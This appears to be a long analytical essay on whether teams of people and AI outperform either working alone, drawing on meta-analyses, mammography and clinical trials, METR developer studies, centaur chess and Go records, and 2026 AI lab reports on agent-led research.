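Statistical theory sets limits on what a team could achieve if it used its members' knowledge well, and experiments show how close real people come to those limits. A test of team complementarity must compare people alone, the AI system alone, and the two together on the same tasks.

Most of the results that Vaccaro and colleagues collected in *AutoAnalysis* come from experiments without an AI-alone arm, although that arm is the cheapest to run because it needs no volunteers. Many researchers only want to know whether a tool helps its users, and they can learn that by comparing people working with and without it.

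### Experiments from 2020 to 2023

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, accepted only experiments with all three arms. They found 106, published between January 2020 and June 2023, which gave them 370 effect sizes, because many experiments tested several groups or measured several outcomes. To compare tests with different scoring systems, they converted each result to Hedges' $g$:

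$$g = J\,\frac{\bar{x}_1 - \bar{x}_2}{s}.$$

Here $\bar{x}_1$ and $\bar{x}_2$ are the average scores in the two conditions, $s$ is the standard deviation of scores within a condition, and $J$ corrects for small samples and equals 0.98 with 20 people in each condition. If test scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a $g$ of 0.64 is an improvement of about 6.4 points. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 is a medium one.

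| Comparison | $g$ | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Team against people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Team against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where people were better alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| The same, in tasks of choosing between options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, in tasks of creating something | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

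On average, people did better with AI than alone, but the human-AI team did worse than the better of the two working alone. Whether a team gained or lost by working together depended on whether the person or the AI was better alone. The hotel reviews and bird pictures described earlier are examples of the two cases.

Where the AI system was stronger, people also improved by a $g$ of 0.74 with its help, which was more than they improved on average. Without the AI-alone arm, these results would have looked impressive, even though people on average made the AI system's answers worse.

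The rows of the table compare different experiments, with different tasks and participants, so they don't show what happens on a single task as AI gets better at it. If the averages did hold for individual tasks, a task would move from the third row to the fourth as AI improved, and the person would go from raising the team's score to lowering it.

The way the experimenters arranged the work may also explain much of the losses. In over 95 per cent of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI system's answer. If the AI system is the better judge, this leaves the decision to the weaker judge. Only three of the experiments assigned the person and the AI system separate parts of the task in advance. Their average was 0.22, with an interval from −0.42 to 0.87, so dividing the work might have helped a lot or done harm.

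The results also varied widely. Vaccaro and colleagues estimate that about 98 per cent of the variation reflects real differences between the experiments rather than chance, so the average of −0.23 is a poor prediction for any one workplace. The average is also probably slightly too low, because the baseline is the score of the person or the AI alone, whichever was higher, and the higher of two noisy scores tends to overstate true performance.

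### Experiments with generative AI

Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) caution in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* that most of these experiments predate today's language models and many used simple classifiers. A reader might hope that people work better with a machine they can talk to.

So far they don't seem to. *AutoAnalysis* covers only generative AI, and its 420 papers hardly overlap with the earlier collection. People did better with AI than without it ($g = 0.53$), but the team did worse than whichever of the two was better alone ($g = -0.35$, interval −0.52 to −0.18). This interval overlaps with the earlier one, so the shortfall hasn't clearly grown. When Vaccaro and colleagues left out eight unusual experiments, the shortfall shrank to 0.20.

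AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the numbers. To check the work, the researchers had an agent from another company redo samples of 30 papers at each stage. It agreed with 90 per cent of the decisions on abstracts and 83 per cent of the decisions on full papers, and found no errors in the extracted figures. A larger worry is that the comparison with AI alone uses only 54 experiments. The review also includes only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to publish, so the latest models are bound to be under-represented.

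Teams did better when the person and the AI system handled different parts of the task. This is weak evidence for the suspicion that the usual arrangement wastes their abilities, because researchers may choose to divide a task when it divides easily, and Vaccaro and colleagues tested many factors like this one without adjusting for the number of tests.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, attribute part of the disappointing record to how the experiments were designed. They re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 review and found that participants had little chance to learn when to trust the AI. A typical experiment was a single session of 30 cases with no practice, and only 10 of the 74 studies gave participants feedback on which answers had been right.

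Teams with feedback had an average $g$ of 0.12 relative to their better member, compared with −0.17 for teams without it. Neither figure is clearly different from zero. The gap was larger when the AI system also explained its answers (0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without). An explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing, and feedback may teach people to recognize those errors. The 0.30 comes from only 24 effect sizes, and feedback was not randomly assigned in any of the studies.

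Berger and colleagues also had case-by-case data from three studies. Where the cases contained useful clues, participants gradually learned to follow an AI system that was better than they were. This brings the team's accuracy closer to the AI's. To exceed it, people have to learn which of the AI's answers are wrong, and that gets harder to practise as wrong answers become rare.

### Thirteen models with different training compute

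*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) reports the experiment that bears most directly on compute. Over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did a task from their own profession, such as evaluating suppliers' contracts or analysing the results of a test on customers. Merali randomly assigned each of them to work without AI or with one of 13 language models, which differed in release date and training compute. A task took about 26 minutes on average and paid $15, plus $15 more if an expert graded the work at 5 or more out of 7.

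Access to any of the models raised basic pay from $0.69 to $1.24 a minute, because people finished sooner, and the average grade rose from 3.32 to 3.91. Merali reports that a 2023 experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues also found substantial gains in speed and quality when management consultants used AI.

Each additional year of model progress cut the time per task by about 8 per cent. A tenfold increase in training compute cut it by about 6 per cent, which is small compared with the gain from having a model at all.

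To divide the yearly gain, Merali first estimated how much of it growing compute could explain. Training compute had been growing about 6.1-fold a year, so on a logarithmic scale its contribution was

$$0.0608 \times \log_{10} 6.1 \approx 0.048$$

out of a total of 0.083. Merali credits compute with 56 per cent of the gain and algorithmic progress with the other 44 per cent, although these rounded figures work out at 58 and 42, which the paper also gives. The 44 per cent is a residual, like the $A$ in $C = A \times T$, and here it also includes anything users learned about working with AI.

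The split is close to the one in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which attributes roughly half to efficiency, but the agreement may be luck. The estimated effect of compute has a p-value of 0.31, so its margin of error is far larger than the effect. The data are compatible with compute having contributed nothing or all of the gain. Merali also estimated the effect of compute without holding the release date fixed. Models with more compute tend to be newer and have better algorithms, so some of the gain credited to compute may belong to algorithms.

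The results on quality are clearer. For tasks that required only analysis and writing, Merali also had the experts grade answers the models produced alone. A tenfold increase in compute raised those grades by 0.51 points. People working alone received an average grade of 3.52.

| Model | Model alone | Person with the model |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker models | 3.3 to 3.7 | about 4.3 |
| Strongest models | 5.0 to 6.0 | about 4.3 |

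Teams using the weaker models showed complementarity, because people turned mediocre drafts into better reports than they or the model could produce alone. With the strongest models, people made the reports worse. The team's grade didn't depend on the model's compute.

Unlike the 2024 review, this comparison keeps the tasks and the participant pool the same and changes only the model. If scores rise 0.51 points with each tenfold increase in compute, a model that scores 3.5 alone needs about 46 times as much compute to reach the team's 4.35. If compute grows 6.1-fold a year, the human contribution to these reports would keep the team ahead of a model working alone for only about two years.

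Merali suggests that people stop improving a report once it seems good enough. That can't be the whole explanation, because the average team fell short of the grade that would have doubled its pay. Someone with one of the strongest models would probably have earned more by submitting its answer unchanged. The participants may not have known that. Each did only one graded task, so they had no chance to learn how good their model was.

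The tasks were also short. Most participants came from an online research platform, though Merali's tests of competence and attention rejected about 90 per cent of applicants. A consultant who has worked with a client for years may know things that no model does. The experiment couldn't measure the effect of such knowledge, because the instructions contained everything a participant needed.

AI helped much less with tasks that required other software, such as extracting figures from long documents and running tests on them. It raised total earnings, including bonuses, by $0.34 a minute on these tasks and by $1.58 a minute on analysis and writing. But participants used the models through a chat window with few tools. An agent that can open the documents and run the tests itself might do far better, so we can't use this gap to predict which tasks people will keep.

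Merali projects that better models could raise American productivity by about 20 per cent over a decade. This figure is the product of the share of work that AI affects (19.9 per cent), the gain in productivity on that work (175 per cent) and labour's share of the work's cost (57 per cent). In the framework behind the calculation, however, the second factor is the share of cost saved, which can't exceed 100 per cent. A 175 per cent gain makes a worker 2.75 times as productive, which saves 64 per cent of the labour cost. With that figure, the formula gives about 7 per cent.

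### Breast screening

Medical trials are larger and have more at stake. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to either this method or screening with AI. The AI system decided whether one or two radiologists would read each scan, and it helped them detect cancers.

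Screening with AI found 80.5 per cent of cancers, compared with 73.8 per cent for the standard method. Both correctly cleared 98.5 per cent of healthy women. The remaining cancers were found between screenings, at a rate of 1.55 per thousand women with AI and 1.76 without, a difference that could be due to chance. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, the AI system also cut radiologists' reading workload by 44 per cent.

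Radiologists found more cancers with AI while doing little more than half the reading. The trial had no AI-alone arm, so it doesn't show whether the AI system would have found just as many cancers by itself or missed many that the radiologists caught. The trial also can't separate the benefit of using AI to sort the scans from the benefit of using it to help detect cancers.

Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, did assess the AI system alone. Radiologists and the AI system examined the same women's scans, so the researchers could compare several combinations. *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence* gives the counts for two radiologists and for one radiologist with AI. The radiology news site AuntMinnie gives the counts for the other combinations.

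| Who read the scans | Cancers found |
|---|---|
| AI alone | 246 |
| Two radiologists | 250 |
| One radiologist and AI | 261 |
| Two radiologists and AI | 269 |

The AI system alone found almost as many cancers as two radiologists and gave far fewer false alarms, 768 per 100,000 women against 1,382. With one radiologist added, the AI system and radiologist together found 15 more cancers than the AI system alone, and a second radiologist raised the total by another 8. This is team complementarity when measured by cancers found. The first radiologist had to read somewhat under 4,000 scans for each extra cancer. A screening service could reasonably decide that this is worth paying for, but it would also have to consider the false alarms that another radiologist adds.

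In Spain, a team led by Esperanza Elías-Cabot tested what happens when radiologists don't look at most scans. AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports that the study included 31,301 women and that the AI system cleared about two-thirds of the scans as low-risk without any human reading. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* reports that the AI strategy and the standard one together found 252 cancers, including 54 that only the AI strategy found and 24 that only the standard one found. The AI strategy therefore found 228 cancers and the standard one found 198.

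Of the 24 cancers that the AI strategy missed, 11 were in scans it had cleared, so human readers would have found about one more cancer for every 1,900 of those scans. Nine of the 11 were in tomosynthesis scans, a kind of three-dimensional mammogram. A service could catch most of the 11 by having people read the low-risk scans of that type but not the other low-risk scans.

People can also dismiss what a machine finds. British breast screening services also use two readers, with arbitration usually when they disagree. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) replaced the second reader with a Google AI system on past scans from about 46,000 women. Pairs of specialists then arbitrated without knowing the outcome or which women later developed cancer, but the researchers had more than three years of follow-up data.

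Before arbitration, the first reader or the AI system had flagged 34 per cent of the cancers that screening would otherwise have found only in the next round, three years later, compared with 13 per cent for two human readers. After arbitration, the figures were 8 and 6 per cent, so the arbitrating specialists had dismissed most of the AI system's flags on these cancers.

The specialists had reasons to dismiss the AI system's warnings. Arbitration in the AI arm removed about 3,900 false alarms, but it also dismissed roughly 120 cancers. Warren and colleagues examined 84 cancers that the AI system had flagged and the specialists had dismissed. In 36 of them, the AI system had marked the wrong place, so its warning was right only by accident or for a reason nobody could see. In another 24, it had marked the cancer and nothing else. A specialist who could tell those 24 from the false alarms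 would have improved the results considerably.

Overall, the AI arm detected about the same share of cancers as two human readers, 49.2 per cent against 48.0 per cent. Both figures are low because the totals include cancers that appeared years later. Readings fell by half, but arbitrations rose by 53 per cent. Assuming an arbitration takes five times as long as a reading, the AI arm still took 40 per cent less time.

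*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested the same AI system alone on about 116,000 mammograms. The AI found 54.1 per cent of cancers, compared with 43.7 per cent for the first human reader, and correctly cleared 94.3 per cent of healthy women. The arbitrated team found 49.2 per cent of cancers and correctly cleared 96.8 per cent of healthy women, so the AI found a larger share of cancers but raised false alarms more often. Neither is clearly better, because they were tested on different women and the AI's alarm threshold is adjustable. A fair comparison would adjust the threshold until the AI raised as many false alarms as the team, then compare how many cancers each found.

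When hospitals connected this system to their live scans, its scores shifted and the threshold needed resetting. Someone has to notice such a shift. That is a different job from reading scans, and none of these trials measured it.

### Diagnosis with language models

Diagnosing from a written case is closer to what language models do best. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 experiment in which Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors up to six cases to work through in an hour. Doctors with a language model had a median score of 76 per cent, compared with 74 per cent for doctors with only their usual resources. That difference could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it.

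In this experiment, the AI alone did much better than the doctors, but using it barely helped them. This may be partly because of how they phrased their questions, since the model could only work with what they told it. The "dominance trap" described earlier can also reduce a team's accuracy, but through the opposite failure, in which people stop correcting a stronger machine.

Students gained much more than the doctors did. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* describes a randomised trial with 68 students. Those with a language model gave the correct diagnosis in 77.5 per cent of cases, compared with 32.4 per cent for those without one. In one case, a disease that inflames the blood vessels, 85 per cent of students with the model were right and nobody without it was. The augmentation in that case was very large, but the diagnosis presumably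 came from the model.

The more recent *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* tested doctors with and without an AI system's help during the consultation. Their odds of success were 0.56 times those of the AI alone when they worked without help, and 1.24 times when they had it. Team complementarity would produce this order, but the interval for the second figure runs from 0.45 to 3.44, so doctors with help could also have done much worse than the AI alone.

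Larger samples would settle this, but so far medicine has few. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) searched four databases up to June 2025 and found only ten peer-reviewed studies that met its criteria. Only two of them could be pooled to estimate diagnostic accuracy. The pooled estimate was 1.59 times the accuracy of unaided clinicians, but the interval ran from 0.08 to 32.74, too wide to show whether the models helped or hurt. Where studies compared clinicians alone, AI alone and the two together, the combination didn't always beat AI alone. Language models also improved the quality of medical notes, but 26 to 36 per cent of the notes contained factual errors, so a person who checks them carefully could still add a good deal.

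### METR's trials with software developers

In software development, the arm without AI has become hard to run, which is the opposite of the problem in medicine. In early 2025, METR asked 16 experienced developers to list a total of 246 tasks from their own open-source projects, and randomly chose whether they could use AI on each one. The developers expected AI to save them time, but tasks took 19 per cent longer with it (confidence interval 2 to 39 per cent).

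METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools, 57 developers and over 800 tasks. The ten developers who had been in the first trial now finished tasks 18 per cent faster with AI (confidence interval: 38 per cent faster to 9 per cent slower). The 47 new recruits finished 4 per cent faster (15 per cent faster to 9 per cent slower). Both intervals include the possibility that AI made no difference.

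METR thinks the true gains were larger, because the trial was losing the people and tasks that benefit most from AI. More developers now refused to take part, since they would have to do half their tasks without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably reduced participation too. Among those who did take part, 30 to 50 per cent said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take the developer 20.

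Leaving out a few such tasks can badly distort the result. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take 20 hours by hand, and AI cuts eight to 18 hours and the other two to 2 hours (invented figures). AI saves 26 per cent of the time across all ten tasks, but if the developer leaves out the two that AI speeds up most, the measured saving is only 10 per cent.

Task times also became unreliable, because some developers worked on something else while an agent was busy and found it hard to say how long a task had taken. Others abandoned tasks when they learned they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of the tasks assigned without AI. Some also said AI had changed which tasks they attempted and the quality of the finished work, which a measure of speed leaves out.

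In its *Progress Report* for the winter of 2025–26, METR concludes that recent models speed developers up materially. This conclusion is reasonable, but it rests more on the likely direction of the bias and on what developers said than on the measured times. METR calls the data very weak evidence for the size of the gain and warns that developers' own estimates are unreliable, as the first trial had shown.

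METR is considering shorter and more intensive trials, better pay, and fixed tasks that participants can't choose. Any of these could restore the comparison between developers with and without AI. But neither trial had an AI-alone arm, so even a precise estimate of the speed-up wouldn't show what the developers added. METR measures agents working alone, but on its own test tasks. To learn what developers add, it would have to give an agent tasks from the developers' own projects and compare its work with theirs.

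## The record of chess and Go, where machines passed people long ago

An experiment measures what people add to one generation of machines, while the record of chess covers decades, from engines (chess programs) that beginners could beat to engines that nobody can beat. Engines took about 49 years to go from beginner level to superhuman play, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess*. TechSpot puts the rating of Stockfish, a leading engine, at about 3653, nearly 800 points above the peak rating of grandmaster Magnus Carlsen. By the usual rating formula, a player rated 800 points below an opponent would score about 1 per cent of the available points.

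The evidence that teams of a person and an engine, known as "centaurs", used to beat the best engines is weaker than people usually suggest. Hardly anyone has tested the other common claim, that these teams stopped beating the best engines in some particular year.

### Teams against engines, 1998 to 2017

In June 1998 Garry Kasparov, whom Deep Blue had beaten a year earlier, played Veselin Topalov in the first match of "Advanced Chess", in which both players could consult a computer. According to *The First "Advanced" or "Freestyle" or "Centaur" Human & Computer Chess Event*, Kasparov used Fritz 5 and Topalov used ChessBase 7.0. The Independent reported that the match ended 3–3, with two wins each. Kasparov had recently beaten Topalov 4–0 in a quickplay match (Hartston, 1998, *Chess*), so the computers may have narrowed the gap between them. No engine played alone, so the match couldn't show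 whether Kasparov with Fritz played better than Fritz alone.

The online "freestyle" tournaments that began in 2005 allowed engines to play alone. Entrants could use any help they liked, and each player had an hour plus 15 seconds a move. Two amateurs from New Hampshire, Zackary Stephen and Steven Cramton, won the first event with three home computers. Their American ratings were 1381 and 1685, far below master level, and in the final they beat a grandmaster who also had computer help. ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* (2005) reports that two Hydra machines, with 16 and 32 processors, did not reach the last eight. One engine reached the last eight without human help, then lost to a grandmaster with a weaker computer.

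That is decent evidence for teams, but it comes from few games. The amateurs' success also proved hard to repeat. Nickel (2007), *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*, includes a freestyle rating list from two years later, on which their team was 33rd and an engine playing alone was fourth.

The second event, in 2006, came closest to a controlled comparison. *Zor-Champ wins Freestyle Tournament* (Nickel, 2006) reports that Vasik Rajlich finished second using his own engine, Rybka, and that Rybka playing alone finished third. The organisers allowed only 45 minutes plus 5 seconds a move, but planned to return to the longer limit so that people could play "a more constructive role". This suggests that people's contribution already depended on how much time they had.

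In 2007 a 32-processor machine called Mission Control, running Rybka with no human help, won the sixth event's main tournament against 111 other entrants. The machine came sixth in the ten-player final, which teams dominated, but one player who tied for second had let his engine play all but two of his games.

For the University at Buffalo's *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, Kenneth Regan used Stockfish 4 to judge moves rather than results. The games were from 2005 to 2008, about half from freestyle events and half from engine competitions. Freestyle entries took 85 of the top 100 places for how often their moves matched Stockfish's choice, but their average error per move was slightly worse than the engines'. Neither measure is quite fair, because many of the best engine results came from matches that allowed more thinking time, and matching Stockfish's moves doesn't necessarily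 mean winning.

The largest head-to-head score comes from a 2014 tournament with 90 minutes a player. After 18 of its 29 rounds, *The Freestyle Battle 2014* (Nickel, 2014) counted 24 wins, 13 losses and 59 draws for teams against engines, or 53.5 points to 42.5. If the two sides had been equally strong, teams would have won at least 24 of the 37 decisive games about one time in twenty. The teams also played White, and so moved first, in 54 of the 96 games.

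Thirty of those games were against Cryptic, a private engine that ran on unusually powerful computers, and the teams won four, lost four and drew 22. So in 2014 teams outscored the other engines as a group but only tied with Cryptic, one of the best-equipped.

By 2017 the gap between teams and engines had almost closed. In *IC Ultimate Challenge Tour 2017*, the player Juan Molina, who posts as Ozymandias, calculated ratings after about 20 rounds of a tournament with a $20,000 prize fund. Leaving out an entrant who had played one game, two engines came first with 2600 and 2594, followed by three teams with 2587 to 2589. With an 11-point lead, the top engine would score about 51.6 per cent against the best team. After the event, with two teams leading the standings, Molina wrote in *$20,000 ICUC* that a team still plays better than an engine but that the difference had become "negligible".

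No single test marks the end of the teams' advantage over engines. Capitalist Imperialist Pig's *Rise of the Machines....Again* (2013) quotes the economist Tyler Cowen, who wrote that year that the best teams were better than engines around 2008 at ninety minutes a game, but that 2013 or 2014 "may be another story". Marginal Revolution, the blog he co-writes, later declared the teams' era over in *The Age of the Centaur is *Over* Skynet Goes Live* (2017), citing the paper on AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess by playing against itself. The abstract the post quoted reported an impressive result for an engine but described no match against a team.

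Teams of a person and an engine probably had an edge over most engines at about an hour a game from 2005 to 2008, and perhaps until 2014. But nobody in these tournaments compared a team with the same engine playing alone on the same hardware over enough games to measure what the person added.

### What the person did, and what replaced it

One job for the human players was to choose between engines. In ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005), Stephen and Cramton describe picking about three candidate moves, analysing different ones separately and then comparing the evaluations of two engines, Shredder and Fritz. In the game that decided the final, nearly every engine ranked a pawn advance first, but Stephen and Cramton moved their queen to force their opponent to put his own queen on a worse square before advancing his central pawns.

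A program can now choose which chess AI to use. Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024) quotes an account of a system that combines up to ten differently trained AI players, starting with AlphaZero. The system switches approaches when one gets stuck, and it played better than AlphaZero alone.

People also steered games towards positions that engines misjudged. An engine searches only a limited number of moves ahead, called its "horizon", and misses anything beyond it. Mission Control lost the first game of the 2007 final this way. At move 24 its opponents played a quiet bishop move that worked only because of a sacrifice six moves later. The machine found the sacrifice two or three moves too late, and resigned. More compute lets an engine search further ahead, so an opponent has to set a longer trap.

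People also contributed by choosing which positions the engine should search. In a 2014 game that Nickel examines, Erdogan Günes could have won with a queen check, but his engines rated the position a draw and he accepted that assessment. In later tests on an ordinary desktop machine, Stockfish took three minutes to find the check, and Houdini took 80 minutes to show the first sign of it. When somebody entered the next few moves by hand, Stockfish found the winning idea in half a minute. A person who suspected an attack could therefore save the engine a lot of searching, but a fast enough machine finds the move without the hint.

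Much of the teams' advantage came from preparing openings. They had the white pieces in 20 of their 24 wins against engines in 2014, and Nickel concluded that their edge almost vanished when they gained no advantage from the opening. Computers took over much of this work too. Thomas Zipproth, who builds a library of computed opening lines, wrote in the 2017 discussion that for about a year and a half he had found no openings that more calculation couldn't solve, apart from a few unusual types of position.

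Meanwhile, people still took time to enter moves and sometimes clicked on the wrong square. Molina (2014), in *Ozymandia on the Importance of Blunders*, lists several games from that year's tournament in which a mouse slip or a mistyped move changed the result. Such errors mattered less when human judgement added a lot, but once it adds only a few rating points, one slip can cancel the benefit.

### Correspondence chess and the draw ceiling

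People should remain useful alongside engines longest in correspondence chess, where they have days for each move and the international federation allows engines. CCLA, an American correspondence league, lists the results of the world championship finals, which go back to 1950.

| Final | Years | Games drawn |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1950–53 | 26% |
| 10 | 1978–84 | 43% |
| 20 | 2004–11 | 68% |
| 25 | 2009–13 | 75% |
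| 30 | 2017–19 | 93% |
| 32 | 2020–22 | 88% |

The small drop in the last row is misleading, because one player lost 13 of his 16 games. The other players drew 116 of the 120 games among themselves. A user in the forum thread *ELO rating* counted 126 draws and no wins in the next final. *Not all draws are the same* (Nickel, 2025) puts the draw rate in many tournaments at around 98 per cent.

Jon Edwards won the 32nd final with two victories, one of which came from a clerical error. He told American Chess Magazine (2023) that people had inspired the new ideas and long-term manoeuvres that computers then checked, and that better computers weren't the reason he won. *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (Edwards, 2023) shows how this used to work with an example from 2017, when he played the Russian correspondence champion. He had prepared a bishop move that seemed at first to lose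 a piece. Its strength became clear only four moves later, deeper than a quick engine check would go.

Then engines began to evaluate positions with neural networks, and Edwards thinks humans' main remaining hope may be slow manoeuvring when the pawns are locked. He tried this in the world final, with a plan that required his opponent to push one pawn down the board step by step. The first stages took dozens of moves. Edwards believed he could force the next step too, but only by playing more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, which would have allowed his opponent to claim a draw. He changed plans, and the game was still drawn. If he was right about the position, he had seen further than the engines but couldn't use his plan under the rules.

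All these draws could mean that people no longer add anything, or that they still add something but it doesn't affect the score because both sides are good enough not to lose. If a team drew 98 per cent of its games against an engine and won two of every three others, it would score 50.3 per cent. It would take about 1,800 games to distinguish that reliably from an even contest, and a world final has 136. In 2014 teams won almost the same proportion of their decisive games against engines, 24 of 37, but only 61 per cent of all games between them were drawn, so the teams led by 56 per cent to 44.

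The explanation hardly matters to anyone who only wants to win at ordinary chess, since a 0.3-point advantage isn't worth days of work. It matters more when applying the lessons of chess to other work, where results may have no such upper limit.

Chess organisers can make draws less common by starting games from set openings that favour one side. The main engine championship does this, and the engines play each opening with both colours. My TCEC Experience's *Season 27 superfinal games 91-100, season summary* (2025) records that Stockfish beat its rival Leela by 35 wins to 18, with only 47 draws. So even the best engines differ clearly in strength when the openings are hard enough. Correspondence players have started to try similar openings, according to the forum thread *ICCF tries to value draws*, and Nickel's 2025 tournament tests a scoring system that gives more credit for some draws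 than for others. The players in these correspondence experiments all have engines, so isolating the human contribution would require a match between a human-engine team and the same engine alone, from such openings and with equal hardware.

### What Go players learned

In Go, researchers have studied a different benefit, namely what people learn from a machine and can still use without it. The program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves professional players made from 1950 to 2021. It used a superhuman program to estimate how much each move changed the player's chance of winning, compared with the move the program would have chosen.

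Professionals made significantly better decisions after superhuman programs arrived. They also played more moves that nobody had played before in the same sequence, and these novel moves became more closely associated with good decisions. The researchers suggest that the programs prompted players to abandon traditional strategies and explore. They can't be sure, because the change affected every professional at once, so there was no comparison group.

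Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *How Does AI Improve Human Decision-Making?*, also found that professionals' moves improved, most of all early in the game. Players can prepare opening moves in advance, so some of the improvement may come from memorisation. Younger players improved more than older ones.

This is augmentation, and it is more durable than in most of the experiments with an AI assistant, because the players had no program to consult during the game. It isn't evidence for or against team complementarity. Although the professionals improved, they were still much weaker than the program that graded them.

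A machine that is much stronger than people on average can still have blind spots. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program to exploit KataGo, a leading Go engine, and it won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo. The program was poor at ordinary Go and won by getting KataGo to make serious blunders. Human experts learned its method and beat KataGo without a computer's help. A person could therefore correct a superhuman machine in those positions, although it took another machine to find them.

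### How far the record carries over

Chess and Go suited machines unusually well because fixed rules and definite results let programs learn by playing against themselves. A company can't repeat a negotiation with a real client a million times to see what works. Where feedback is slow or disputed, people may keep contributing for much longer, even if machines have far more compute.

In chess and Go, people also have no private information to contribute. The player and the engine see the same board, whereas a doctor may have heard something from the patient that isn't in the records. In the statistical theory, such independent information lets a weaker judge improve on a stronger one. Chess teams of people and engines lacked it, yet they were still outscoring most engines 17 years after Deep Blue beat Kasparov.

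## Records of AI research, mathematics and employment

The rules of chess define winning, so a person can only add better moves. AI research gives people more ways to contribute, because a researcher also has to choose a problem, design experiments and judge whether a result is worth pursuing. In 2026 several AI companies published figures on how their staff and their AI systems divide this work. The figures record ordinary work rather than controlled trials, and mostly come from companies that sell the AI.

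### Tasks that agents finish alone

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes an "automated research intern" that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction. By mid-August, the company's research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work.

OpenAI followed this with a second report in November, which EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) summarises. Of the tasks researchers gave them that would take a person two to four hours, agents finished an estimated 46 per cent without help in October, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 per cent.

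OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed what they delegate. That alone could greatly raise the success rate. Suppose agents always complete 80 per cent of easy tasks and 20 per cent of hard ones (invented figures). If easy tasks rise from 5 to 43 per cent of what researchers delegate, the success rate doubles from 23 to 46 per cent with no improvement in the agents. OpenAI's agents surely did improve, but its figures don't distinguish that improvement from better delegation.

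From August to mid-October, agents succeeded without help on 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to run and serve finished models.

Even a 25 per cent success rate can save time if a person can check the result quickly. Suppose a task takes a person three hours and checking an agent's attempt takes half an hour. At 25 per cent, the person checks every attempt and redoes the task three times in four, which takes 2.75 hours on average. At 79 per cent, the average falls to 1.13 hours, almost half of which is checking. As agents improve, people do less of the work themselves, and checking becomes a larger part of what remains.

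In the six months before OpenAI's September report, researchers also stepped in at least once in over half of the four- to eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. The company used an AI classifier to judge success and counted only tasks whose outcome it could establish. Its figures don't show how many of the interventions were necessary.

According to OpenAI, people still set research priorities and decide which ideas to pursue. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the text its agents produced, but share of text is a poor measure of influence, because an agent can suggest a good experiment in one sentence and then write thousands of lines of code to run it.

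Interviews are better evidence of who supplies the ideas. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026) reports that OpenAI staff credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that came up in the interviews. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, they said the company's coding agent had helped generate key insights about pretraining. Staff still complained about the agents' research judgment, but one researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

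### Work that AI leads and people supervise

Anthropic tried to measure AI's share of all its research and development, including work that nobody had delegated. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that AI developers publish such figures, along with data on oversight and compute use. The Chinese technology site IT之家 describes the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and sorted them into 378 detailed categories. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated how far AI had taken it over.

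By this measure, Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. "Led" means it did most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervised. Claude led or collaborated on more than 90 per cent of the work, but did none of it with full autonomy.

The index has two weaknesses. The first is that Claude rated its own maker's use of Claude. The second is that Anthropic weights tasks by how long people would take to do them, so a short decision that determines six months of experiments counts for very little. If people still make the short, important decisions, a rising index will overstate how far AI has replaced them.

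Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that about 88 per cent of code changes at Google DeepMind still needed a person to steer or contribute, even though AI wrote most of the production code. This doesn't necessarily mean that Google's staff do more than Anthropic's, because the two companies may classify similar work differently. Anthropic counts a task as led by AI when a person supervises it, while Google may include a similar task in the 88 per cent because someone steered it.

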